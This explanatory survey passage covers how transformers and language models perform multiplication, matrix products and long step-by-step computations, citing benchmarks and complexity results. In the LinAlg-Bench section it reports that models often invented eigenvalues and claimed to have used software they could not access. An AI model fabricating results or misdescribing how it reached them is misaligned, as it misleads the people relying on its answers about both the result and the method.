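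Wei places the products of the binary digits in a grid, with aᵢ × bⱼ in row i and column j. At each step, the numbers outside the first column move one row down and one column towards it. In the first column, each cell keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the row below. Every step therefore involves only neighbouring cells.

For 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary, all four products are 1, and two of them start in the first column. The table shows that column's contents at each step.

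| Step | Ones | Twos | Fours | Eights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The other two products arrive in step 1, and the remaining steps resolve the carries. The result is one 8 and one 1, which make 9.

Wei trained a neural cellular automaton, a small network that applies the same local rule to every cell, with 321 parameters on numbers of two to six bits. It made no errors at any length tested, up to 4,096 bits (about 1,233 decimal digits), with 50 random pairs at each of the longer lengths. Small transformers trained on the same grid learned to predict a single step perfectly, but their accuracy fell to zero on longer numbers when they had to repeat the step many times.

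These results are narrower than the title suggests. The grid already contains every partial product, so the automaton only has to add and carry. It trained on correct intermediate states, which an ordinary program produced by applying the rule. Each cell also came with a signal showing whether its number was odd or even, which makes carrying easier to learn. The experiments cover only binary numbers, and the transformers had just 6,625 parameters.

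The two sides also use "long-range" in different senses. For Bai and colleagues, it means that the answer depends on distant input digits. No layout can change this, because 4,726 and 4,727 will always give different middle digits. For Wei, it means that a single step has to reach across a long distance, so information that travels from cell to cell does not count. Distant information takes more steps to arrive in the grid. The automaton needed 4,106 steps for the 4,096-bit numbers, while a transformer that answers at once has a fixed number of layers.

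Bai and colleagues' successful network is evidence against the strongest version of Wei's argument. It solved four-digit products using the ordinary one-line layout, so the layout alone cannot explain why the other network failed. Wei's automaton has a clear advantage on longer numbers, since Bai and colleagues tested their networks only on numbers of the same length as those used in training.

How numbers are represented can also make a large difference to transformers. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) encoded each number as a single token containing the bits of its floating-point form. With this encoding, a six-layer transformer with 117 million parameters learned basic arithmetic almost perfectly. It trained on 30 million examples for each task, and its multiplication training moved from easy problems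 to harder ones.

Kreitner and colleagues also explain why a different encoding suits addition better than multiplication. The encoding represents a number as a set of clock hands that turn at different speeds. To add two numbers, a network only has to add the angles of matching hands. To multiply them, it has to combine information from many hands of both numbers to find the position of each hand of the product. This supports Wei's general point that the difficulty of a calculation depends partly on how its input is represented.

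### Recent language models

Current models can multiply short numbers without writing any steps, but their accuracy drops quickly as the numbers get longer. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (July 2026) reports that, when answering immediately, most models solve over 90 per cent of three-digit multiplications, but even frontier models fail at five-digit ones.

Small models still fail on shorter numbers. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five of them in October 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B got 26.5 per cent of three-digit products right. Accuracy generally fell as the number of carries rose.

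Its wrong answers were off by only 1.1 per cent on average. When the tens digit was wrong, it still had the correct parity (odd or even) 92.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 44 per cent for a random wrong digit. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself. The effect was weaker in two related models and absent in models from Meta and Google.

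Written reasoning makes a large difference when models multiply long numbers. Kreitner and colleagues tested 2025 frontier models on 500 multiplication problems with numbers of up to 15 significant digits. The table gives the share of exact answers and the average number of tokens per problem.

| Model | Correct with little or no reasoning (%) | Tokens | Correct with maximum reasoning (%) | Tokens |
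|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2 | 21 | 97.8 | 8,749 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.2 | 22 | 64.2 | 5,789 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 20.2 | 12 | 63.6 | 6,921 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6 | 101 | 42.2 | 11,901 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.6 | 22 | 27.8 | 13,698 |

GPT-5 improved the most, but used more than 400 times as many tokens. These results support claim (d) for GPT-5, which can do the calculation, but very inefficiently. The prompts prohibited calculators and other tools, but Kreitner and colleagues could not check what the commercial systems did internally, and they treat those scores as upper limits. Some of the problems used much shorter numbers, so even the low scores without reasoning probably overstate how well the models multiply two 15-digit numbers.

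Newer models may have closed the gap. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 answers right. The test repeats seven fixed problems five times each, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. The models may have memorised some of these, or used hidden reasoning or a tool. Frontier models that answered immediately still could not multiply five-digit numbers, so the correct nine-digit products are unlikely to have come from a single pass per token.

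*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) presented the same problems as numerals, number words, images and speech. The models could read the numbers accurately in every form but still failed at exact multiplication, so misreading the numbers does not explain the failures.

Models also make errors in addition. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) asked models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to add two numbers and write only the answer. Most made errors even with 20-digit numbers, usually because they misaligned the digits or got a carry wrong. Only a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code avoided a clear drop in accuracy as the numbers grew to 100 digits.

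## Matrix products and linear algebra

Most of a transformer's computation is matrix multiplication, yet a language model can fail to multiply two small matrices in its prompt. The two kinds of multiplication are largely unrelated. In a forward pass, the hardware multiplies activations by weights, and attention also multiplies activations by one another. Engineers programmed these operations, so the results are correct, apart from rounding, regardless of what the model has learned. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and uses nearly all of them once per token, so it performs about 175 billion multiplications for each token it generates.

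To answer "7 × 8", the network needs weights that turn the vectors for these tokens into a high score for "56", and training has to find those weights. None of the entries in the vectors has to equal 7 or 8, and multiplying the entries together does not give 56.

### Counting the work

Each entry in a matrix product combines one row of the first matrix with one column of the second. If the first row is (1, 2) and the first column is (5, 7), the top-left entry is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. Two matrices with n rows and n columns therefore take

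n³ multiplications and n² × (n − 1) additions

or 1,000 multiplications and 900 additions for 10 by 10 matrices.

Suppose the entries are single digits and a model writes out every product and running total. Each multiplication and the addition that follows take roughly eight tokens, so the whole calculation takes about 8,000. A model that lists only the products and the final sums needs about 2,200 tokens, but then has to add ten numbers at once. At 100 tokens a second, the longer version takes 80 seconds. A processor core that does a billion operations a second finishes the same 1,900 operations in about two microseconds, 40 million times faster.

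The gap in arithmetic is even larger. A model of GPT-3's size does about 350 billion additions and multiplications per token, so 8,000 tokens take about 1.5 trillion times as many operations as the matrix product itself. That ratio is far larger than the factor of a million that Byrnes guessed for tree search, though a user would still wait less than two minutes.

If a model gets one operation in 1,000 wrong, and the errors are independent, it has only a 15 per cent chance of getting all 1,900 operations right.

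### One product and a chain of products

A single matrix product needs little depth. All the multiplications can happen at once because none depends on another, and constant-depth threshold circuits can both multiply integers and sum lists of them. The product is therefore in TC0, the complexity class that bounds what fixed-depth transformers can compute.

A long chain of matrix products is harder to compute. A network can multiply neighbouring matrices in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on, which takes three rounds for eight matrices and ten for 1,024. No known method uses the same number of rounds for chains of every length, and most theorists believe none exists.

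Permutation matrices, which have a single 1 in each row and column and 0 everywhere else, show why. Multiplying a list by such a matrix rearranges the list. These two matrices act on three objects:

| P: swap the first two | Q: swap the last two |
|---|---|
| 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 |

Applying P, then Q, then P to the list A, B, C gives B, A, C, then B, C, A, then C, B, A. The items each matrix moves depend on the current arrangement, so the first P swaps A and B, while the second swaps B and C. A solver can't find the result just by counting how often each matrix occurs, because P followed by Q gives B, C, A but Q followed by P gives C, A, B. It has to keep track of the current arrangement or combine the matrices in order.

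Constant-depth threshold circuits, which define the class TC0, can find the final arrangement of up to four objects. For five or more, David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the problem is among the hardest in NC1, the class of problems that logarithmic-depth circuits of two-input gates can solve. A fixed-depth transformer could handle chains of every length only if TC0 and NC1 were the same class, which most theorists doubt.

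Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on a task of shuffling five objects, which is equivalent to multiplying a chain of 5 by 5 permutation matrices, one per token. According to their theory, 32 layers are enough for a chain of 107 shuffles and 80 layers for about 440,000. Ordinary matrices add another difficulty because the entries of the product grow as the chain gets longer. The product of ten 10 by 10 matrices with single-digit entries can contain 19-digit numbers.

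### Transformers trained on matrices

In the first systematic experiments, reported in *Linear algebra with transformers*, Charton (2021) trained small transformers (10 to 50 million parameters) on nine problems, using random matrices and answers computed with the numerical package NumPy. The networks wrote their answers without intermediate steps. Charton rounded all numbers to three significant digits and generally counted an answer as correct if its total error was within a set percentage of the total size of the correct entries.

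The best network multiplied 5 by 5 matrices to within 0.5 per cent of the correct answer in 99.9 per cent of cases. An approximate answer is a much easier target than the exact products of long numbers in the previous section.

Larger matrices made learning more difficult in the harder problems, such as finding a matrix's eigenvalues, the numbers λ for which the matrix turns some non-zero vector v into λ × v. Networks reached 99 per cent accuracy after 40 million examples with 5 by 5 matrices and 60 million with 8 by 8. With 10 by 10 matrices, the best six-layer network had reached only 25 per cent after 360 million examples, even with a tolerance of 5 per cent.

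Two changes removed this obstacle. Training on a mixture of sizes from 5 by 5 to 15 by 15 gave 100 per cent accuracy at the same tolerance. A network with 24 decoder layers learned the 10 by 10 case from 32 million examples, while one with eight decoder layers needed 85 million. The original failure was therefore specific to that network and its training data.

The choice of training matrices mattered just as much for unfamiliar inputs. A network trained on Charton's usual set, symmetric matrices with independent random entries, found the eigenvalues of similar matrices almost every time but scored 0 per cent on matrices whose eigenvalues were all positive. When Charton instead drew the training matrices' eigenvalues from a Laplace distribution, which produces more extreme values, the network scored at least 94 per cent on every type of matrix tested, including the usual ones. *What is my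 math transformer doing?* (2022) similarly reports that networks trained to invert only positive symmetric matrices failed on other symmetric matrices.

Inverting a matrix means finding the matrix that gives the identity matrix (1s on the diagonal, 0s elsewhere) when the two are multiplied. Charton's best network inverted 90 per cent of 5 by 5 matrices to within 5 per cent, but only 24.7 per cent to within 0.5 per cent. Nearly all the failures at the 5 per cent tolerance involved ill-conditioned matrices, for which a small error in the input or the calculation causes a large error in the result. These matrices are difficult for any numerical method, so Charton did not attribute the failures to the architecture. The network took 1 millisecond per inversion, compared with 0.04 milliseconds for NumPy, and Charton did not suggest replacing NumPy.

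*Approximating Matrix Functions with Deep Neural Networks and Transformers* (Padmanabhan and Brugiapaglia, 2026) applied the same approach to harder calculations, including the matrix sign function and the matrix exponential. The matrix sign function replaces each eigenvalue with 1 or −1 according to the sign of its real part, and the matrix exponential extends eˣ to matrices. The table shows how often the networks came close enough to the correct answer with the number encoding that worked best on 3 by 3 matrices.

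| Function | Tolerance (%) | 3 by 3 matrices (%) | 5 by 5 matrices (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 5 | 97.0 | 1.2 |
| Sign | 1 | 88.4 | 1.2 |
| Exponential | 5 | 99.6 | 93.9 |
| Exponential | 1 | 24.8 | 1.8 |

The network learned to approximate the exponential roughly at both sizes, but rarely precisely. It failed almost completely on the sign function for the larger matrices, where no encoding did better than 1.9 per cent. It failed to learn the matrix sine and cosine even for 3 by 3 matrices.

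These failures do not establish a limit on transformers. Each main network had nine layers and was trained on about 30 million examples, fewer than Charton's networks needed for the eigenvalues of 5 by 5 matrices. Padmanabhan and Brugiapaglia do not report whether the failures persist with larger networks or longer training.

### Precision

More layers do not necessarily make a network precise. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to find a vector x that satisfies Ax = b, given a 20 × 5 matrix A and a vector b. Gradient descent solves this problem by repeatedly improving a guess for x. More steps make the answer more precise until its precision reaches the limit of the computer's arithmetic.

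The transformers improved quickly at first, but 32 and 64 layers gave similar results. Their average squared error stopped falling at about 10⁻⁸, roughly a million times the limit of about 10⁻¹⁴. Because these errors are squared, the typical error was around 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁷, or about a thousand times too large.

The trained networks were also sensitive to the scale of their inputs. When the researchers made the inputs ten times larger, a 12-layer network's squared error rose by a factor of 100 million. If its relative accuracy had stayed the same, the error would have risen by a factor of 100. The network had evidently not learned gradient descent as a general procedure.

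To find the cause, Liu and colleagues trained transformers on the separate operations that gradient descent needs. Two layers were enough to copy numbers and to form fixed weighted sums with a squared error of 10⁻⁸. When multiplying pairs of numbers, even eight layers only reduced the error to 10⁻⁶. The networks received the numbers directly as vector entries, so the difficulty did not come from splitting them into digits.

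Attention multiplies activations, but it then exponentiates the results and rescales them to add up to 1. Liu and colleagues proved that one layer of such attention with a single head cannot exactly square every possible input. This type (a) claim is narrow because it does not rule out close approximations or other designs.

They then replaced standard attention with operations built only from additions and multiplications, and reduced the random variation in training. Three-layer networks of this kind learned to perform one step of gradient descent precisely. When applied repeatedly, the networks reached a squared error of about 10⁻¹³. The training taught them the individual steps, so they did not learn the whole calculation from problems and answers alone.

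### Inverting matrices with hand-set weights

Choosing a transformer's weights by hand avoids the difficulty of learning them. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023), Giannou, Rajput and colleagues designed a 13-layer transformer with one attention head per layer that approximately inverts matrices. Its input contains a program, a memory and a scratchpad. Each pass through the looped layers executes one instruction.

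The program uses Newton's method. Starting from a suitable guess X for the inverse of A, it repeatedly calculates

new X = X × (2I − A × X)

where I is the identity matrix. With ordinary numbers, the method finds the inverse of 4 from a first guess of 0.2 by producing 0.24, 0.2496 and then 0.24999936. Each round squares the relative error and requires only multiplication and subtraction.

*On the Existence of Universal Simulators of Attention* (2025) points out that this method only approximates the inverse, and describes a five-layer design that computes it exactly. This design uses cofactors, which come from smaller matrices inside the original, and the work grows very quickly with matrix size. Inverting a 10 by 10 matrix uses 100 matrices of size 9 by 9, each of which uses 81 of size 8 by 8.

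Giannou and colleagues show by construction that suitable weights exist for a looped transformer, which is a result about expressivity. They warn that their way of setting the weights has nothing in common with how developers train language models.

### Language models working on paper

Most language models can now multiply small matrices by writing out their working. *LinAlg-Bench* (Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq, 2026) tested ten models on problems with matrices of up to 5 by 5, without calculators or code. The table shows how many of the 5 by 5 problems six of the models answered correctly. A determinant is a single number calculated from all the entries of a square matrix.

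| Model | Products (of 20) | Determinants (of 50) | Eigenvalues (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 20 | 50 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 20 | 37 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 27 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 19 | 0 | 0 |

Six of the ten models got every product right, and the weakest, Qwen2.5-72B, got 12 right. Scores varied much more on the determinants, although all ten models had solved at least 46 of 50 when the matrices were 3 by 3.

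The models' choice of method does not fully explain the difference. One way to calculate a determinant is to expand it into many separate terms. Gaussian elimination needs fewer operations, but each step uses the results of earlier ones and often involves fractions. When Agarwal and colleagues told weaker models to use elimination, an early mistake with a fraction made everything after it wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only one of 19 problems (5.3 per cent), and Mistral Large solved 26.9 per cent of the problems it had previously failed.

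Agarwal and colleagues attribute the failures to a limit on working memory, but their data make this doubtful for at least one model. GPT-5.2 computed 14 of 30 determinants correctly when the matrices were written in LaTeX, a typesetting notation, and 27 when the same matrices were written as plain lists.

The near-zero eigenvalue scores also need careful interpretation, because each model had one attempt per problem, usually with a limit of 8,192 or 16,384 tokens, and answers that exceeded the limit counted as wrong. Invented answers were a bigger problem than the token limit, however. In 205 of the 300 attempts at 5 by 5 eigenvalues, the models set up the right equation, remarked on its complexity and then made up values, often claiming to have used software that they could not access.

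### People and matrices

In the comments on *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, Byrnes and the commenter who had pointed out how slowly people multiply matrices discussed whether such failures matter. The commenter found multiplying even tiny matrices in the head harder than driving a car or recognising a dog, although those tasks need far more computation. People who train with an imaginary abacus calculate faster, but they do so by using an ability that otherwise serves fine hand movements.

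Part of the disagreement was a misunderstanding. Byrnes had listed matrix multiplication as something that neural networks are built from, while the commenter had taken it as an example of something they do badly. Byrnes answered that people have no low-level access to their own brains, and that GPT-3 would likewise do poorly if asked to simulate one of its own attention layers. He concluded that people's trouble with matrices was no evidence either way about which operations general intelligence can be built from.

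The commenter is right that slowness at multiplying matrices does not rule out general intelligence. But Byrnes's main claim is about the search through generative models that he thinks the brain performs, and mental arithmetic is weak evidence of whether a transformer can do that search with little compute.

Byrnes is right that a failure on written matrices tells us almost nothing about the underlying machinery, since GPT-3's hardware multiplies matrices correctly while the model gets the written ones wrong. The failure is still evidence about what a model has learned, especially how reliably it carries out a long procedure. Language models scored from 0 to 100 per cent on the same 5 by 5 determinants, so one model's poor result cannot be generalised to all transformers.

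### Finding a faster method

A model can also help find a better way to multiply matrices, without doing the multiplication itself. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses language models to propose changes to computer programs. Ordinary software runs and scores each new program, and the best ones become the starting point for further changes. For matrix multiplication, these programs searched for methods that use fewer multiplications.

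Multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices by the usual method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Splitting each 4 by 4 matrix into four 2 by 2 blocks, and using his method both to combine the blocks and to multiply them, reduces the total to 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers, counting each multiplication of two complex numbers as one and ignoring additions. This was the first improvement on 49 in that setting in 56 years. For arithmetic modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1, DeepMind's AlphaTensor had already found a method that takes 47.

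The new method does not assume that a × b equals b × a, so the entries can themselves be matrices, and a program can apply the method repeatedly to multiply larger matrices. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, five levels of the method take about 255 million multiplications, compared with 282 million for Strassen's method and 1.07 billion for the usual method. The language models did not have to do this arithmetic reliably, because a computer can check a proposed method exactly.

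## Working in written steps and calling outside programs

The limits on fixed-depth transformers apply to a single forward pass, and a chain of thought adds another pass for every token. For example, a transformer that tracks five objects through a series of shuffles can write down the arrangement after each shuffle. Each new arrangement then depends only on the previous arrangement and one shuffle, so a few layers are enough for a series of any length.

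### How much written steps add

The gain from written steps depends on how many the model may write. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out what transformers with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can compute in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. In the table, n is the number of tokens in the input.

| Written steps | What the transformer can compute |
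|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Only problems in L |
| About n | All regular languages, among other things |
| About n² | Reachability in directed graphs, among other things |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

A regular language is a set of texts that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise by reading one symbol at a time. The shuffling task is a regular language whose machine has one state for each of the 120 arrangements. Reachability is harder when each edge runs in only one direction, and most theorists believe this version lies outside L. If so, log n written steps are too few to solve it. Merrill and Sabharwal could not name any problem for which so few steps help.

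The proof compares the transformer with a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. A transformer can reproduce t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. Conversely, about t² + n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough for a Turing machine to reproduce a transformer that writes t tokens.

Each token that the transformer writes records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To take the next step, the transformer needs the symbol in the current cell. The recorded movements add up to the cell's position, and the transformer then has to find the last step at which the machine wrote there. However, attention produces averages instead of sums, so cell 3 appears as 3/6 at the sixth token and as 3/9 at the ninth. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation,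 a standard part of transformers that rescales a vector to a fixed length. The pairs (3/6, 1/6) and (3/9, 1/9) point in the same direction, so rescaling makes them identical and attention can match them. The proof assumes idealised attention and a slightly modified form of the normalisation.

### Turing completeness and cost

A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, given unlimited time and memory. Transformers that write intermediate steps are Turing-complete, but this is weak evidence of what they can do in practice. *Planning with Transformers* (Futuhi and Sturtevant, 2026) describes work by Lewandowski and colleagues that found similar computational power even in language models with random weights.

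The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. A model that generates 100 tokens a second and uses one token per step would need about 116 days to simulate a program of a billion steps, which a processor core can run in about a second. Merrill and Sabharwal call a polynomial number of passes through a large transformer "likely intractable in practice".

One forward pass can do far more than one step of a Turing machine, so a model does not have to write out every step. The practical question is how short the written work can be.

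### The minimum length of written work

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that several tasks need a chain of thought at least about as long as the input. The proofs cover a simplified transformer with hard attention, in which each head reads a single position instead of mixing information from many. The table leaves out constant factors.

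| Task | Minimum length | Best method found |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether N bits contain an odd number of 1s (parity) | N | N |
| Find the median of N numbers | N | N |
| Multiply two N-digit binary numbers | N | N × log N |
| Decide reachability with E edges and V vertices | E × log V | E × log V |

The proof first fixes some of the input bits, chosen so that the attention heads mostly read those bits. Each internal value then depends on only a few of the remaining bits. If the chain of thought is much shorter than the input, fixing a few more bits determines every token in it, including the answer, while many input bits are still free to change. This is impossible for parity, because changing any one bit changes the answer. Multiplication is similar, because the middle digits of a product depend on much of the input.

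The written work for schoolbook multiplication of two N-digit numbers grows as N². Amiri and colleagues found a shorter method, based on the Fourier transform, that obtains the column totals without writing out every pair of digits. Its written work grows as N × log₂ N. For two 1,000-digit binary numbers, N² is a million and N × log₂ N is about 10,000, although the actual lengths also depend on constant factors.

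In experiments, two-layer networks learned to multiply binary numbers of up to 16 digits with the shorter method, but failed to generalise without written steps. Networks that wrote out a search solved reachability problems with 5 to 35 vertices with perfect accuracy, while those that didn't did no better than chance except on very small graphs. The networks could still learn parity with about two of every three running results left out, but not with more left out.

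These minimum lengths do not apply to every transformer. Ordinary attention, unlike hard attention, can average over many positions, and idealised networks with this ability and enough padding can multiply numbers of any length without written steps. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether any realistic transformer could learn a much shorter chain of thought for these tasks. Their results suggest that implicit chain of thought, which worked for four-digit products, may stop working as the numbers get longer.

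### One long chain or many short ones

A developer can run many short chains of thought and take a majority vote among their answers, instead of running one long chain. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches on graphs with two separate parts, where the model has to decide which of two vertices is in the same part as the starting vertex.

They proved that one chain can solve every such problem if its length may grow as a fixed power of the number of vertices. A majority vote over chains of constant length does little better than guessing, even if the number of chains also grows as a fixed power, because a single threshold gate can count the votes and the system therefore stays within TC0. Like the limit on reachability in a single pass, this limit on voting depends on the unproved assumption that TC0 does not contain all of L.

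The gap becomes exponential for an abstract searcher that can only look up the neighbours of vertices it has already reached. Mirtaheri and colleagues used a graph with many sections in a row, each with a short route and one twice as long. The searcher cannot identify the shorter route when it enters a section, so it will probably take many of the long ones. If it runs out of steps before the end, it has to guess.

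Suppose there are 200 sections and the searcher may take 20 per cent more steps than the shortest path needs. By their formula, a single run is right at most 50.25 per cent of the time, and a majority vote needs about 7,500 runs to be right two-thirds of the time. With 400 sections, the vote needs more than a billion runs. If the searcher may take twice as many steps as the shortest path needs, a single run through 200 sections succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time.

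This exponential gap holds for the abstract searcher, but nobody has proved it for transformers. The experiments suggest a similar gap, however. For both a small transformer trained on the task and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, there was a range of lengths in which using slightly shorter chains meant that many more were needed. Long chains also have a disadvantage, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones and so takes more computation than the last.

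### Errors over many steps

A longer chain also gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, and no errors are corrected, a chain of n steps is right with probability pⁿ. At 99.9 per cent accuracy per step, a 1,000-step chain is right 37 per cent of the time. Raising that to 90 per cent would require an error rate of about one in 9,500 steps.

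Checking each step makes a long calculation much more likely to succeed. If a checker catches 99 of every 100 wrong steps and the model retries those steps, the error rate falls from about one step in 1,000 to about one in 100,000. The chance of getting through 1,000 steps without an error then rises from 37 to 99 per cent. This requires checking every step and repeating about one in 1,000.

A model notices some mistakes only later, for example when a search reaches a dead end. If it can backtrack, it loses only the work done since the mistake. If it makes one such mistake in every 1,000 steps and notices it 50 steps later, the total work grows by about 5 per cent.

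An analysis by Dziri and colleagues, on which Futuhi and Sturtevant build, allows for the chance that a model recovers from a mistake. If ε is the chance of an error at each step and c is the highest possible chance of recovering from one at each step, the probability that a very long calculation is wrong is at least

ε / (c + ε)

With ε at 0.001, this is 100 per cent if recovery is impossible, about 9 per cent if c is 0.01, and 1 per cent if c is 0.1. Futuhi and Sturtevant add that ε rises as irrelevant text builds up in the prompt, because attention spreads over more tokens. In their simplified one-layer network, accuracy eventually falls to that of a random guess.

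A model that checks its own work may still fail to recover from its errors. When Futuhi and Sturtevant asked Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B to search mazes, it often wrote long passages to repair earlier mistakes but introduced new ones in the process. Checking works best when an ordinary program can recognise a wrong step, such as an illegal move in a puzzle.

### Learning from written steps

Written steps can also reduce the amount of training a task requires. In the subset parity problem, a network might receive 100 bits and have to output whether a particular ten of them contain an odd number of 1s, without being given the positions of those ten. There are about 17 trillion possible sets of ten, and a set with nine right bits and one wrong one predicts the answer no better than a coin toss. If the training examples also give the parity of two of the relevant bits, the network only has to find the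 right pair among 4,950, and further steps can add one bit at a time. Amiri and colleagues cite several proofs that intermediate steps make such problems easier to learn, including those by Wies and colleagues (2022) and Kim and Suzuki (2024).

Ordinary parity must be hard for a different reason, because every bit counts and there is no hidden set to find. According to Amiri and colleagues, Hahn and Rofin (2024) traced the difficulty to the function's sensitivity, the number of single-bit changes that would alter the answer. A transformer can represent a highly sensitive function only with weights so finely balanced that a slight change stops them from working, and gradient descent rarely finds such weights on long inputs. When the network writes the running parity after each bit, each new token depends only on the previous result and one more bit.

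Most experiments, such as Qiu and colleagues' tests on five-digit multiplication, compare training with and without written steps on a fixed amount of data. Written steps clearly helped a lot in those tests, but such a comparison does not measure how many more examples the network would have needed without them. Problem size still matters with written steps, since Saparov and colleagues' networks needed more training on larger graphs even when they searched one step at a time.

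Someone usually has to supply the written steps. Reinforcement learning can sometimes reduce this need by rewarding a model for correct answers and letting it find useful steps itself. When Mirtaheri and colleagues trained transformers this way on their graph problem, the models' chains of thought gradually grew longer.

### Search traces and the collapse on puzzles

One way to teach a model to plan is to train it on written records of searches. Searchformer, a model by Lehnert and colleagues (2024), learned from records of A*, a search method that always explores the position with the lowest sum of distance travelled so far and estimated distance left. In *Stream of Search*, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) trained a model on searches written out as text, including wrong turns and backtracking. Ordinary programs had produced the searches in both cases, as they had for the chess model that wrote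 out its own search trees. Futuhi and Sturtevant note that Searchformer's performance fell as its tasks became more complex, and they attribute this to the growing record, which stays in the model's input.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, widened the dispute over planning. They tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, on puzzles whose size they could vary. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

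On easy puzzles, standard models matched or outperformed reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but the accuracy of both fell to zero on the hardest ones. InfoQ's *Apple's Illusion of Thinking Paper Explores Limits of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the reasoning models reduced their reasoning effort around the point where accuracy collapsed. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt did not prevent the failures. Apple's summary page, *Illusion of Thinking*, concludes that the models have limits in exact computation.

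*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that some solutions were too long for the models to write out, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty because a long solution may consist of many easy steps. Its human author credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing.

The length of the Hanoi solutions helps explain why accuracy can fall so suddenly. The table assumes ten tokens per move, independent errors and no correction.

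| Disks | Moves | Tokens | No errors at 99.9% per move | No errors at 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 0% | 4% |

A model that makes each move with 99.9 per cent accuracy, whatever the puzzle's size, would usually solve the puzzle with eight disks but almost never with twelve. A model can therefore fail on larger puzzles even if its accuracy on each move stays constant, and a correct procedure in the prompt would not remove occasional slips.

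The objection about output length is sound for 15 disks but not for ten. Kreitner and colleagues' models wrote about 10,000 tokens for a single multiplication, so a reasoning model can write out a ten-disk solution. The reply suggests that the reduced effort reflects some awareness of the models' own limits, but the models may simply have learned to stop early on problems that look too long. The original experiments used models from early 2025, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. They show that those models were unreliable, but they don't establish a limit on what transformers can do.

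### A small model in a loop

Futuhi and Sturtevant's own system, Chain of Computation, carries out much longer plans. An ordinary program keeps a list of instructions in an external memory and gives a small transformer only the current one. The transformer either performs a move or replaces the instruction with simpler ones. For three disks, the process begins like this.

| Step | Instruction shown to the model | What the model writes |
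|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move 3 disks from peg 1 to peg 3 | Move 2 disks from peg 1 to peg 2; move disk 3 from peg 1 to peg 3; move 2 disks from peg 2 to peg 3 |
| 2 | Move 2 disks from peg 1 to peg 2 | Move 1 disk from peg 1 to peg 3; move disk 2 from peg 1 to peg 2; move 1 disk from peg 3 to peg 2 |
| 3 | Move 1 disk from peg 1 to peg 3 | The move itself |
| 4 | Move disk 2 from peg 1 to peg 2 | The move itself |
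| 5 | Move 1 disk from peg 3 to peg 2 | The move itself |
| 6 | Move disk 3 from peg 1 to peg 3 | The move itself |

Futuhi and Sturtevant also used the system on BlocksWorld, in which the model rearranges stacked blocks, and the Pancake Puzzle, in which it sorts a stack by repeatedly flipping the top part. They trained networks of about 25 million parameters from random weights on 500 examples for each size from 5 to 40. The networks solved all 50 new puzzles at every size. In a test of all 40,320 starting orders for eight items, the only flaw was two needless flips when the pancakes were already in order.

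Much less training data was often enough. With 30 examples per size, the success rate stayed close to 100 per cent up to size 35, and at size 40 it was 92 per cent for BlocksWorld and 82 per cent for pancakes. With five examples per size, the networks solved none of the largest puzzles. Each example contains a complete step-by-step solution, which gives far more guidance than a puzzle with only its final answer.

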